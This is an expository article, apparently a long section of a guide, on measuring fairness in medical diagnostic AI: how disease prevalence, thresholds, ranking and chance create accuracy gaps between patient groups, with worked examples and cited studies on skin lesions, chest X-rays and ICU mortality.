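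The number of patients from a group in the training data doesn't always determine how far that group falls short of its best achievable accuracy. When Petersen and colleagues studied Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, they replaced some of the men in the training data with women, and performance improved slightly for both sexes. They explain that the signs of disease are similar in men and women but noisier in one sex, so the network learns more about both sexes from the cleaner examples.

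*Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that the difficulty of a case matters more than the choice of model, although the models it studied outline tumours in scans rather than make diagnoses. Differences between patients explained more of the variation in performance than differences between models, and tumour grade and earlier surgery were among the strongest factors. This suggests that some cases are harder for any model, but patients who are rare in every model's training data would also be hard for every model.

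### Telling a shortfall from a harder task

One approach Petersen and colleagues recommend is to train on more and more patients from the group and track how accuracy changes. Suppose the invented test comes from a network, and its accuracy in the second group is 72.1% after training on 400 of that group's patients, 74.7% after 1,600 and 76.0% after 6,400. The gains are 2.6 points and then 1.3. If they keep halving each time the data quadruple, further gains will total 1.3 points, and accuracy will level off at a ceiling of 77.3%. At 400 patients, the network was 5.2 points below that ceiling. The first group's ceiling is 84.1%, so 6.8 points of the gap would remain however many patients joined the study.

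Comparing networks trained on different samples can also help show whether a group's accuracy can be improved. If their predictions for the group's patients differ, more data should help. If they all give similar, uncertain predictions, the inputs probably don't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis.

Both checks rely on correct labels. Suppose a model is right for 90% of older patients, but a random 10% of their labels are wrong. The model and the label will both be right in 81% of cases and both be wrong in 1%, so they will match in 82%, which is the model's measured accuracy. More training data would not raise that figure, and the task would look harder than it is. Petersen and colleagues therefore put checking the labels first, usually with help from medical experts.

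If the task really is harder for one group, the remedy is better data. A second measurement can raise the best achievable accuracy. If the two readings are independent and have bell-curve scores, the combined distance between healthy and sick patients is the square root of the sum of the squared distances. The invented test has a distance of 1.5 in the second group, and adding a reading with a distance of 1.32 would raise it to √(1.5² + 1.32²), or 2.0, the same as in the first group. Petersen and colleagues suggest hormone levels as a possible extra input where hormones affect a diagnosis in women. As a successful example, they cite a study by Daneshjou and colleagues, who greatly reduced performance differences between skin colours by training further on images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

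### A separate model for each group

A hospital does not have to choose between Models X and Y. It could use Model Y for the first group and Model X for the second, and get accuracies of 88.5% and 80.2%. In *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that losses for well-served groups are unnecessary, because a clinic can keep the old model for them after it finds a better one for the others. They propose using more computing power to train one model per group.

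Choosing the training data for each group's model is hard, because the group's own data may be too few and data from everyone may dilute what is specific to the group. Xu and colleagues tested this on Fitzpatrick-17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions, counting skin types I to III as light and IV to VI as dark. For light skin, training on types I to IV gave 2.1% better results than training on all types. For dark skin, training only on dark-skinned patients gave worse results than training only on light-skinned patients, probably because the light-skinned set is much larger.

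Their method, SPARE, weights each training image using two networks, one that diagnoses the condition and one that predicts the patient's group. For each network, it measures a distance, the size of the smallest change to the image that would flip the prediction. A small distance for the diagnostic network means the image is borderline and therefore instructive. A small distance for the group network means the image resembles those of the target group, and the distance is zero if the image already looks like it belongs to that group. SPARE averages the two distances into d and weights the image by e^(−d), so instructive images that resemble the target group's count most.

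On Fitzpatrick-17k, SPARE improved results over the best existing methods by 3.7% for dark skin and 4.0% for light skin, and it matched or beat those methods on the usual fairness measures. This is good evidence that both groups can gain at once. It is weaker evidence about neglected minorities, because ordinary training on this collection already worked better for dark skin, and light skin, which has more images, gained more from SPARE.

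Tan, Wang and colleagues also train a specialist model for each group, but use it only if it does no worse than the ordinary model on validation data. One version of their method then chooses the combination of models that minimizes

accuracy gap − λ × overall accuracy

where λ sets how much overall accuracy matters. No group falls below the ordinary model, but a group can still miss out on an improvement. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the ordinary model's accuracies are 84.1% and 77.3%. A specialist model could raise the first group to 88.5%, and none helps the second. Using it would widen the gap by 4.4 points and raise overall accuracy by 2.2, so the formula rejects it unless λ is above 2. The first group would then keep a worse test purely to keep the gap small.

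Separate models also make more work for clinicians. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* warns that they would have to manage competing diagnostic standards, which could itself cause misdiagnoses.

### What counts as achievable

Nobody can observe the best achievable accuracy, because Petersen and colleagues define it by a perfect choice of model and infinitely many patients. No experiment can prove that a model has reached this limit, since a better model might still be found. The 77.3% in the learning-curve example is an extrapolation for one kind of network and one kind of image. The finding that the task is harder in one group is therefore always provisional, and it can be convenient for developers who want to stop work.

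The most accurate threshold can also miss many cases in a group where disease is uncommon (38% of them for the invented test at a prevalence of 20%). Aiming for the best achievable accuracy in each group is easier to defend if "best" means separating sick from healthy patients as well as possible, with the threshold set by how much harm each kind of error does.

A model can also accurately predict the wrong quantity. Petersen and colleagues describe a commercial algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, that predicted patients' healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs. Because racial groups had unequal access to care, its risk scores were severely biased. A separate, more accurate cost predictor for each group would not have removed this bias.

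Resources for improving diagnoses are limited, even if diagnoses themselves aren't scarce. A team that can afford only one project might have to choose between raising accuracy by 2 points for a group of 9,000 patients, which gives 180 more correct diagnoses, and raising it by 10 points for a group of 1,000, which gives 100. A team that counts correct diagnoses will choose the large group, and may do so again next year. Each choice passes the positive-sum test because no group loses. Belhadj and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may favour larger or better-represented groups over those with the greatest need. Under minimax, the money would go to the smaller group if it is also the worse served, but it could keep going there long after that group had reached its ceiling.

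The hardest objection is that past choices may have caused the gaps. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems (2026)*, a study of how people judge unequal performance, describes the view that gaps are fair if they come from "legitimate distributional differences or task difficulty". That view depends on what counts as legitimate. A diagnosis may be hard in one group because researchers developed the measurement on other people, or because nobody paid for confirmed diagnoses in that group. The error is irreducible only for the inputs that were collected, and other inputs might lower it. Petersen and colleagues think that near-equal performance is often possible in theory without making any group worse off, and that it should remain the goal even if it requires new data or changes in clinical practice. Their analysis supports Sabuncu and colleagues against levelling down, but it doesn't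 support treating a remaining gap as settled.

### Equal accuracy and equality between people

Zhang (2022) argues in *Affirmative Algorithms* that equal accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary for equality. She writes about the risk scores that help American judges decide whom to detain before trial. She draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that equality means people can relate to each other as equals in a democracy. That requires everyone to have certain basic capabilities, which come from things like food, shelter, education and the vote.

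Zhang argues that equal accuracy is not sufficient for fairness because the worst errors can still fall on one group. The COMPAS risk score was about 60% accurate for both Black and white defendants, but its false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants. Equal error rates would not be enough either. If 20% of harmless defendants in each group went to jail, the damage would be greater in neighbourhoods that had already lost many people to prison. Equal accuracy is also not necessary. Zhang thinks the fairest version of such a score would be more lenient towards Black defendants, regardless of how that affected its accuracy for each group.

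A similar case can arise in medicine. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups are sick, and patients in one group rarely get a second appointment, so a missed case harms them more. Lowering that group's threshold on the invented test from 1 to 0.5 would cut missed cases from 16 to 7 in every 100 sick patients. The group's accuracy would fall from 84.1% to 81.2%, below both the other group's accuracy and the best achievable, but the change could still be right. So the argument counts against maximizing accuracy as much as against equalizing it.

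However, it only partly carries over to diagnosis. A lenient risk score keeps a defendant out of jail, but a lower diagnostic threshold also gives healthy people in the same group nearly twice as many false alarms.

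## What happens to equal accuracy when disease is more common in one group

Suppose a clinic gives the invented test to two groups of 1,000 patients. Half of the patients in one group have the disease, and a tenth of the patients in the other do. Within each group, healthy patients' scores centre on 0 and sick patients' on 2, so the test works identically for both. The clinic uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, because it wants to miss few cases. Sensitivity is then 93.3% and specificity 69.1% in both groups, but accuracy differs by almost 10 points:

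| Group | Sick | Missed cases | Healthy | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% prevalence | 500 | 33 | 500 | 154 | 81.2% |
| 10% prevalence | 100 | 7 | 900 | 278 | 71.6% |

At this threshold the test is much better at recognizing sick people than healthy ones, and the 10% group consists mostly of healthy people.

### The gap formula

Write p_a and p_b for the prevalence in two groups, and Se and Sp for the sensitivity and specificity they share. Accuracy is the weighted average of Se and Sp, so the difference in accuracy is

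Acc_a − Acc_b = [p_a × Se + (1 − p_a) × Sp] − [p_b × Se + (1 − p_b) × Sp] = (p_a − p_b) × (Se − Sp)

In the example this is 0.40 × 0.242, or 9.7 points. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) derives the same result in terms of errors. Under equalized odds, the gap in error rates equals the difference in prevalence times the difference between the false positive rate and the miss rate.

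The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. If disease is more common in one group, a test can therefore satisfy both equal accuracy and equalized odds only when its sensitivity equals its specificity. For the invented test, that happens at a threshold of 1. All five rows below satisfy equalized odds exactly, because both groups always share a threshold:

| Shared threshold | Accuracy, 50% group | Accuracy, 10% group | Difference |
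|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9% | 54.8% | +19.1 |
| 0.5 | 81.2% | 71.6% | +9.7 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 81.2% | 90.9% | −9.7 |
| 2 | 73.9% | 93.0% | −19.1 |

An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the test favours the group with 50% prevalence at a threshold of 0.5 and the group with 10% prevalence at a threshold of 1.5.

An invented parole example from Berk and colleagues is a case of the exception, in which accuracy is equal even though the outcome is more common in one group. Half of the women fail on parole, and two thirds of the men do. The algorithm correctly identifies 60% of the people who fail and 60% of those who succeed, among both men and women, so its accuracy is 60% for both sexes (600 of 1,000 women and 900 of 1,500 men). Berk and colleagues then adjust the men's predictions so that a prediction of success is right equally often for men and women.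 This raises the men's accuracy to 73%, while the women's stays at 60%.

Equalized odds is easier to combine with equal accuracy than with equal predictive values. When disease is more common in one group, only a test that never makes a mistake can satisfy both equalized odds and equal predictive values. Any test with finely graded scores has a threshold where sensitivity equals specificity, because lowering the threshold raises sensitivity from 0 to 100% and lowers specificity from 100% to 0. At that threshold, accuracy equals the same value however common the disease is. If sick patients' scores are distributed the same way in both groups, and so are healthy patients' scores, using that threshold for both groups satisfies equalized odds and equal accuracy. If the groups share only a ROC curve, as when one group's scores are all shifted by the same amount, each group needs its own threshold.

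But nothing about the disease makes 1 the right threshold. Raising the clinic's threshold from 0.5 to 1 would increase missed cases from 33 to 79 in the 50% group and from 7 to 16 in the 10% group. A clinic that chose 0.5 to avoid missing a dangerous disease would be giving up that aim to equalize accuracy between the groups.

The problem shrinks as tests improve. If sensitivity and specificity are both at least 95%, they differ by at most 5 points, so even a 40-point difference in prevalence produces an accuracy gap of at most 2 points.

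### Raising the threshold in one group

The clinic could instead keep the threshold at 0.5 for the 50% group and raise it for the 10% group until the accuracies match. They match at 81.2% when the 10% group's threshold is about 0.86. Per 1,000 patients in that group, false alarms fall from about 278 to 175 and missed cases rise from about 7 to 13.

The change prevents roughly 17 false alarms for each extra missed case. It is worthwhile if a missed case does less harm than 17 false alarms, which is plausible when a positive result leads to surgery and the disease progresses slowly enough for a later test to catch it. When a positive result leads to a second scan and a missed case can be fatal, the change does more harm than good.

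Equalized odds no longer holds after the change. Sensitivity is 87.2% in the group with 10% prevalence and still 93.3% in the other, so a sick person in the first group is now almost twice as likely to be missed. Healthy people in that group benefit, and they outnumber the sick nine to one. Anyone who thinks a sick patient's chance of detection should not depend on how common the disease is in their group will reject this change, even if it reduces total harm.

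### Splitting an accuracy gap into three parts

Real groups usually differ in sensitivity and specificity as well as in prevalence. Adding and subtracting the accuracy that group b's test would have at group a's prevalence splits any gap into three parts:

Acc_a − Acc_b = p_a × (Se_a − Se_b) + (1 − p_a) × (Sp_a − Sp_b) + (p_a − p_b) × (Se_b − Sp_b)

The terms on the right come from the groups' differences in sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. When the groups have the same sensitivity and specificity, only the prevalence term is left, and it is the gap formula above.

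Liang and colleagues' cardiovascular model was 84.8% accurate for White patients and 83.6% for Black patients. About 18% of the White patients' scans showed disease. With White patients as group a, sensitivity contributes −3.9 points to the 1.2-point gap, specificity +5.2 and prevalence −0.1. Prevalence therefore explains almost none of the gap, which is small because the contributions from sensitivity and specificity mostly cancel.

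A weakness of the split is that it depends on which group is labeled a and which is labeled b. Suppose the 50% group uses a threshold of 0.5 and the 10% group uses a threshold of 1, at which its sensitivity and specificity are both 84.1%. The 50% group is 2.9 points less accurate. With the 50% group as a, the prevalence part is zero. With the labels swapped, prevalence gives the 50% group a 9.7-point advantage, but differences in sensitivity and specificity outweigh it.

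Both calculations are correct. One estimates how accurate the test would be with its sensitivity and specificity from the 10% group but the 50% group's mix of patients, and the other does the reverse. An audit should report both, and if they differ widely, there is no single answer to how much of the accuracy gap is due to prevalence.

### The most accurate threshold moves with prevalence

The rule of Patrone and colleagues puts the threshold at the score where a group has as many sick patients as healthy ones. In the invented test, a score x is e^(2x − 2) times as frequent among the sick as among the healthy. The most accurate threshold is therefore

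threshold = 1 + ½ × ln[(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence]

| Prevalence | Most accurate threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Accuracy of calling everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.30 | 9.7% | 99.95% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46.1% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% |
| 90% | −0.10 | 98.2% | 46.1% | 93.0% | 10.0% |

At 10% prevalence, the most accurate version of the test misses more than half of the sick. At 1%, it misses nine in ten and is barely more accurate than never giving a positive result. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give a more extreme example, in which one class outnumbers the other by 999 to 1 and always predicting the common class is 99.9% accurate.

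Patrone and colleagues point out that current standards estimate sensitivity and specificity in one validation population with a fixed prevalence, and they want developers to report them as functions of prevalence instead. This would improve reporting for tests whose threshold changes as an epidemic grows or fades. It would also show people in a low-prevalence group how many of their cases the most accurate threshold misses.

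If the clinic gave each group its most accurate threshold, accuracy would be 84.1% in the 50% group and 93.0% in the 10% group. That is 8.9 points higher in the 10% group, even though the test would detect 46% of cases there, compared with 84% in the 50% group.

A model can produce this pattern even with a single threshold. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, compare models that are given a patient's group with models that are not. Under what they call label shift, prevalence differs between groups, but sick patients look the same in every group, and so do healthy patients. A model that uses only the image then has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group. The best possible model that is also given the group generally has different sensitivity and specificity across groups,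 because it uses each group's prevalence to improve its predictions. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, since a model that does as well as possible for every group will usually perform differently across them.

### Lines of equal accuracy on the ROC plot

The conflict is easier to see on an ROC plot. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) shows that prevalence does not change the shape of the ROC curve as long as the score distributions of the sick and the healthy stay fixed. The clinic's two groups therefore have the same curve. Prevalence only affects which points on the plot are equally accurate.

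Raising the false positive rate by one point loses (1 − prevalence) points of accuracy. Raising sensitivity by one point gains as many points as the prevalence. Accuracy stays the same when the two cancel, so all operating points with the same accuracy lie on a straight line with slope

(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence

The lines of equal accuracy have a slope of 1 in the 50% group and 9 in the 10% group. In the 10% group, sensitivity must therefore rise by nine percentage points to offset a one-point rise in the false positive rate. Lines nearer the top left corner represent higher accuracy, so the most accurate threshold is where the highest-accuracy line that still reaches the curve touches it. For the 10% group, this point is near the bottom left, where the curve is steep, at a false positive rate of 1.8% and a sensitivity of 46%.

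The bottom left corner of the ROC plot represents a rule that never gives a positive result. In the 10% group, that rule is 90% accurate, as is every point on the equal-accuracy line through the corner. A test is more accurate than that rule only if its sensitivity is more than nine times its false positive rate. At a threshold of 1, the invented test's sensitivity is 5.3 times its false positive rate, so it is less accurate than the rule. At a threshold of 1.5, the ratio is 10.3, so it is slightly more accurate.

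The two groups' lines for 81.2% accuracy, one with slope 1 and one with slope 9, cross at a single point, where sensitivity and specificity are both 81.2%. Groups with different prevalences can share both an accuracy and an operating point only where their lines for that accuracy cross. Here the crossing lies below the invented test's curve, so a clinic could put both groups there only by making the test worse than it needs to be.

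Provost and Fawcett call these lines "iso-performance lines". To account for harm as well as prevalence, they multiply the slope by the harm of a false alarm and divide it by the harm of a missed case. In their example, negatives outnumber positives five to one, so the slope is 5 if both errors are equally harmful and one fifth if a miss is 25 times as harmful as a false alarm.

With the same 25-to-1 ratio, the slope for the 10% group is 9 ÷ 25, or 0.36, and a line with that slope touches the curve at a threshold of 0.49. A clinic using this ratio would therefore be almost exactly right to use 0.5 in the 10% group, and raising it to 0.86 to equalize accuracy would be a mistake. In the 50% group, the clinic should use a threshold of −0.61, because so many patients are sick that finding one more case justifies the extra false alarms. Accuracy would then be 63% in the 50% group and 71% in the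 10% group. The thresholds that minimize harm here satisfy neither equal accuracy nor equalized odds.

### Skin lesions and chest X-rays

Sutariya and Petersen (2025) give a real example in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups. They trained a standard image-recognition network to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions on 80% of the public ISIC2020 collection and tested it on the rest. They compared each group with patients who differed from it on every attribute that defined the group, and corrected for multiple comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly between groups, but AUC did not. They attributed the accuracy differences mainly to how common malignant lesions were in each group.

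That is the most likely explanation, but their test does not establish it. Where malignant lesions are rare, accuracy is close to specificity, and a large number of benign lesions makes the accuracy estimate precise. The few malignant lesions limit the precision of an AUC, so a real difference in AUC could easily go undetected. A shift in one group's scores would also change that group's accuracy but not its AUC. Comparing sensitivity and specificity between groups at the shared threshold would help distinguish these explanations.

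In other data, differences in prevalence don't fully explain differences in accuracy between groups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network on 178,684 chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281 more. They grouped similar images with a clustering algorithm instead of starting from sex or race. The algorithm used the network's predictions and a description of each image from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and text.

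The algorithm found 15 groups. Prevalence ran from 8% to 61% and accuracy from 0.61 to 0.92. Sensitivity ran from 0.10 to 0.98 and AUC from 0.67 to 0.89, and since neither depends on prevalence in its formula, Bissoto and colleagues concluded that prevalence alone could not explain the differences. Four of their groups show how the measures disagree. The balanced accuracies here are the averages of the published sensitivities and specificities:

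| Group | What the images have in common | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | High model scores | 61% | 98% | 2% | 50% | 0.67 |
| A10 | High model scores, pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% | 0.87 |
| A11 | Low model scores | 90% | 17% | 97% | 57% | 0.79 |
| A7 | X-rays taken from back to front | 92% | 44% | 96% | 70% | 0.89 |

The network calls nearly everyone in A5 sick, so its accuracy is roughly the share of people there who are sick. These figures imply a prevalence of about 61%, the highest of any group. If only 8% of the group were sick, the same behaviour would give an accuracy of about 10%, so the high prevalence makes a nearly useless result look better. In A11 the network misses 83% of the enlarged hearts and still has an accuracy of 90%, about what it would get by calling everyone healthy.

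Part of this spread arises because the algorithm used the network's predictions to form the groups, so some consist largely of high-scoring images and others of low-scoring ones. Almost every image in a high-scoring group is above the threshold, which guarantees high sensitivity and low specificity. The group's AUC also tends to be low because its scores are close together. The ranges are therefore good evidence that the network makes different kinds of error on different images, but its performance would vary less between groups defined in some other way.

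The choice of measure also affected which group Bissoto and colleagues tried to help. They described A10 as the second-worst group, and its accuracy is the second lowest of the 15, but its balanced accuracy is the highest. They retrained the network to protect A10, which raised balanced accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2% on a subset of only 200 annotated images. Reliance on pacemakers is worth fixing, but the network was far more likely to miss patients with an enlarged heart in A11.

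### Balanced accuracy as a remedy

Balanced accuracy removes the part of an accuracy gap that comes from prevalence, because it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight in every group. At a threshold of 0.5, it is 81.2% in both of the clinic's groups, which correctly reflects that the test works equally well in each. Using balanced accuracy can also reverse a comparison between demographic groups. In the chest X-ray study, the network was 87% accurate for White patients and 83% for Black patients, but its balanced accuracy was about 69% for White patients and 75% for Black patients, because it detected 43% of disease cases in White patients and 60% in Black patients.

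However, differences in sensitivity and specificity can still cancel out, as in the earlier example where one group has a threshold of 0.5 and the other has a threshold of 1.5.

Balanced accuracy also implies a judgement about how harmful missed cases are compared with false alarms, and that judgement changes with prevalence. In the 50% group, one missed case lowers balanced accuracy by as much as one false alarm. In the 10% group, it lowers it by as much as nine false alarms, because there are nine times as many healthy people to average over, and at 1% prevalence by as much as 99. It is hard to see why missing the same disease should be nine times worse for a patient whose group has less of it. Balanced accuracy is therefore a better measure of how well a test tells sick people from healthy people than of the harm its errors do.

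Training a model on balanced error can also raise its total error. Zhao and colleagues built a method that gives both outcomes equal weight in the training loss. It also trains the network's internal representation to hide the group among people with the same outcome, which pushes the model towards equalized odds. They tested it by predicting from US census records who earned at least $50,000 a year, which 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. Every other method they tried left an accuracy gap of about 12 points between the sexes. Theirs closed the gap almost completely at its strongest setting, but the total error across the two groups rose. On criminal risk data, where the two outcomes were nearly equally common, their method lost less accuracy than the others did.

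The invented test has the same drawback. In the group with 10% prevalence, a threshold of 1 gives the best balanced accuracy but an ordinary accuracy of only 84.1%, while another threshold gives 93.0%. Whether the lower accuracy is a loss depends on the harms of each kind of error, since the more accurate threshold misses 54 of the 100 sick patients and the balanced one misses 16.

### Reweighting to a common prevalence

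Balanced accuracy is a special case of a more general remedy, which is to calculate what each group's accuracy would be at the same prevalence. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, argue that comparing accuracies from samples with different prevalences is generally not meaningful. They correct for the difference by weighting patients. If a group has prevalence p and the chosen standard prevalence is π, each sick patient counts π ÷ p times and each healthy one (1 − π) ÷ (1 − p) times.

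Reweighting the 10% group to a standard prevalence of 50% counts each sick patient five times and each healthy one 0.556 times. The 93 detected cases become 467 and the 622 correct all-clears become 346, so accuracy is about 81.2%, the same as in the 50% group. Flores and colleagues also adjust the model's probabilities to the new prevalence before applying the threshold, so their full measure is the accuracy a properly adjusted model would have at that prevalence.

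A researcher can get a similar result by resampling. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes drawing test images with replacement to build a test set in which racial groups have similar prevalence, ages and sizes. It compares the original and resampled results for clues to what causes a disparity. Resampling cannot add information, though. If a group has 20 sick patients, the result still depends on those 20 people, even if they are drawn repeatedly until they make up half of the sample.

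The choice of standard prevalence can decide which group the model appears to serve better. At a standard prevalence of 10%, the cardiovascular model of Liang and colleagues would be about 3.5 percentage points more accurate for White patients. At 50%, it would be about 7.5 points more accurate for Black patients, because its higher sensitivity for them would count for more. The same group comes out ahead at every standard prevalence only when the model has both higher sensitivity and higher specificity for that group.

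Flores and colleagues suggest asking clinicians for the lowest and highest plausible prevalence and averaging accuracy over that range. They weight the range evenly in log odds, so a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has about half its weight below 1 in 1,000. This average is more robust than accuracy at a single arbitrary prevalence, but it can hide the fact that one group has higher accuracy in part of the range and the other group in the rest, so plotting both groups' accuracies across the range is more informative.

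Flores and colleagues applied this to predictions of death in hospital, using the APACHE IV severity score and a public subset of intensive-care records from the eICU database. They attributed the accuracy gap between African American and Caucasian patients entirely to different death rates. At equal death rates, the score did consistently worse for African American patients, although their AUC was noticeably higher. The team traced this to poor calibration, meaning the predicted risks did not match how often patients died. African American patients made up only about a tenth of the data and about a tenth of all patients died, so the team treats the example only as an illustration.

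Reweighting fully removes the effect of prevalence only under label shift, when sick patients in the two groups resemble each other and so do healthy patients. Pfohl and colleagues show that if disease also presents differently in the two groups, a gap can persist after reweighting even for the best possible model. The remaining gap could then come from one group having more advanced disease or images that are harder to read, or from a fault in the model.

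### The errors that patients actually get

The best reason to keep ordinary accuracy is that it reflects how common the disease actually is in each group, while balanced accuracy reweights the population. With a threshold of 0.5, 188 of every 1,000 people in the 50% group get a wrong result, compared with 284 of every 1,000 in the 10% group. The test performs equally well in both groups by balanced accuracy, but the 10% group has 124 more false alarms per 1,000 people, with the worry, travel and follow-up appointments that come with them. If that group's local clinic tests 1,000 people and can see only 200 for follow-up, it won't have room for all 371 who test positive.

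People who prefer the adjusted figures can reply that a healthy person has the same 30.9% chance of a false alarm in either group, and that the 10% group has more false alarms only because it has more healthy people. This correctly answers the charge that the test is biased, but it doesn't help the clinic decide what to do.

The actual counts show which errors are numerous enough to be worth preventing. Suppose everyone who tests positive has a second examination that detects 98% of sick people and clears 90% of healthy ones, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's. In the 10% group, false alarms would fall from 278 to 28 per 1,000 patients and missed cases would rise from 7 to 9. In the 50% group, false alarms would fall from 154 to 15 and missed cases would rise from 33 to 43. Accuracy would be 96.4% in the 10% group and 94.2% in the 50% group, much higher than any choice of threshold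 on the first test alone could make it. The remaining gap of 2.2 points would again come entirely from prevalence.

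## Whether a measured gap comes from the model, the threshold or chance

Giving two groups the same prevalence removes only one explanation for an accuracy gap. Suppose half the patients are sick in both of two groups. An audit of the invented test, with a shared threshold of 1, finds that it is 84.1% accurate in one group and about 77% accurate in the other. Any of the following could produce that result:

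| Cause | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker ranking: sick patients' scores centre on 1.5, not 2 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 76.6% | 0.856 | A better model or better data |
| Shifted scores: everyone in the group scores 0.83 higher | 96.6% | 56.7% | 76.7% | 0.921 | A threshold of 1.83 |
| Chance: the test works equally well, but the audit had 60 patients and 46 correct results | 84.1% (true) | 84.1% (true) | 76.7% (measured) | 0.921 (true) | More patients |

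A remedy for one cause does little for the others. If the model ranks patients less well, moving the threshold to its best position, 0.75, raises accuracy only from 76.6% to 77.3%. If the scores have shifted, a new threshold restores accuracy to 84.1% without retraining the model. If the gap is due to chance, there is no fault for either remedy to fix. A test that is truly 84.1% accurate will get 46 or fewer of 60 patients right about one time in twelve.

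### Gaps that arise by chance

An auditor should rule out chance first. The gap between the best and worst groups can't be negative, so sampling error biases it upwards. Suppose the invented test is 84.1% accurate in every group and an audit includes 250 patients from each. Each group's measured accuracy has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 2.3 points. The measured gap between the best and worst groups would average 2.6 points with two groups, 4.8 with four and 7.1 with ten. With ten groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap as large as the one in the table.

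The number of patients needed to detect a real gap between two groups depends on the two rates, p₁ and p₂:

patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false findings to 5% when the groups are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap when it is real. For sensitivities of 80% and 75%, the formula gives about 1,090 sick patients per group. Only sick patients count towards sensitivity, so at 10% prevalence the audit needs about 10,900 patients from each group.

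Accuracy has the advantage of counting every patient, sick or healthy, so detecting a difference between 80% and 75% accuracy takes 1,090 patients per group. A hospital with 2,000 patients in each group could reliably detect a 5-point accuracy gap. If only 200 patients in each group were sick, the smallest sensitivity gap it could reliably detect would be about 12 points.

Comparing accuracy loses its sample-size advantage when the concern is missed cases. At 10% prevalence, a 5-point gap in sensitivity changes accuracy by half a point. Detecting that change when accuracy is about 84% takes roughly 85,000 patients per group, whereas detecting the sensitivity gap directly takes 10,900.

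### Repeated images and many groups

The formula assumes that every result is independent, which is false when one patient contributes several images. A model that misreads one X-ray of a patient will often misread the next one too. The Boston test set used by Lotfinia and colleagues has 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, about four each. If a model was either right on all of a patient's images or wrong on all of them, the extra images would add no information, and chance gaps would be about twice as large as those calculated from the number of images.

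Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this by drawing 1,000 random samples of patients with replacement, keeping each patient's images together. In each sample, they subtracted each group's result on the full test set from its result in the sample, which removes the real differences between groups and leaves only the gap due to sampling. They then counted how often this gap was at least as large as the observed one.

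To check the method, they shuffled the race labels among patients so that any gap was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should report a significant gap in about 5% of such cases. For false positive rates, their test did so in 5.2% of cases, while a test that treated each image as a separate patient did so in 52%. For AUC, the figures were 6.2% and 13.3%. Treating images as patients can therefore make a fair model appear to have unequal false positive rates about half the time.

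Testing many groups causes a similar problem. If a model performs equally well on 20 groups and an auditor tests each one independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction in their toolbox. It first tests the group whose gap would be least likely under equal performance, at 5% divided by the number of tests, then raises that level slightly for each later group. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because the worst result is often the one most affected by chance.

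Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to find. With the 80 groups from the earlier example of sex, race, age and insurance, the strictest significance level is 0.05 ÷ 80, and detecting a gap between sensitivities of 80% and 75% takes about 2,500 sick patients per group instead of 1,090. Few medical datasets have that many in each group, so an audit of groups this narrow will miss most moderate gaps.

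### 133 models with one shared threshold

Lotfinia and colleagues made the largest attempt to separate ranking effects from threshold effects. They took 13 public image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and fitted a simple classifier for each encoder and diagnosis without changing the encoders. This gave 133 models, of which 117 detected one of 13 findings on chest X-rays, such as pneumonia, and the rest detected malignant skin lesions or glaucoma. The data were 702,206 images from ten public datasets.

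Each model had one threshold, which the team set to detect 80% of the positive images in validation data and then kept for every group and hospital. Two hospitals' chest X-rays came with patients' race, the Boston and Stanford collections that appeared earlier. The gaps below are between the best and worst racial groups in the median model:

| Hospital | Measure | Median gap | Gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
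|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | AUC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
| Boston | False positive rate | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 |
| Stanford | AUC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| Stanford | False positive rate | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 |

In Boston, a typical model gave the worst-off racial group 12 more false alarms per 100 images without the finding, and at Stanford 6 more. Chance alone would produce gaps of similar size in both measures, so the contrast between the two isn't only because false positive rates are easier to measure.

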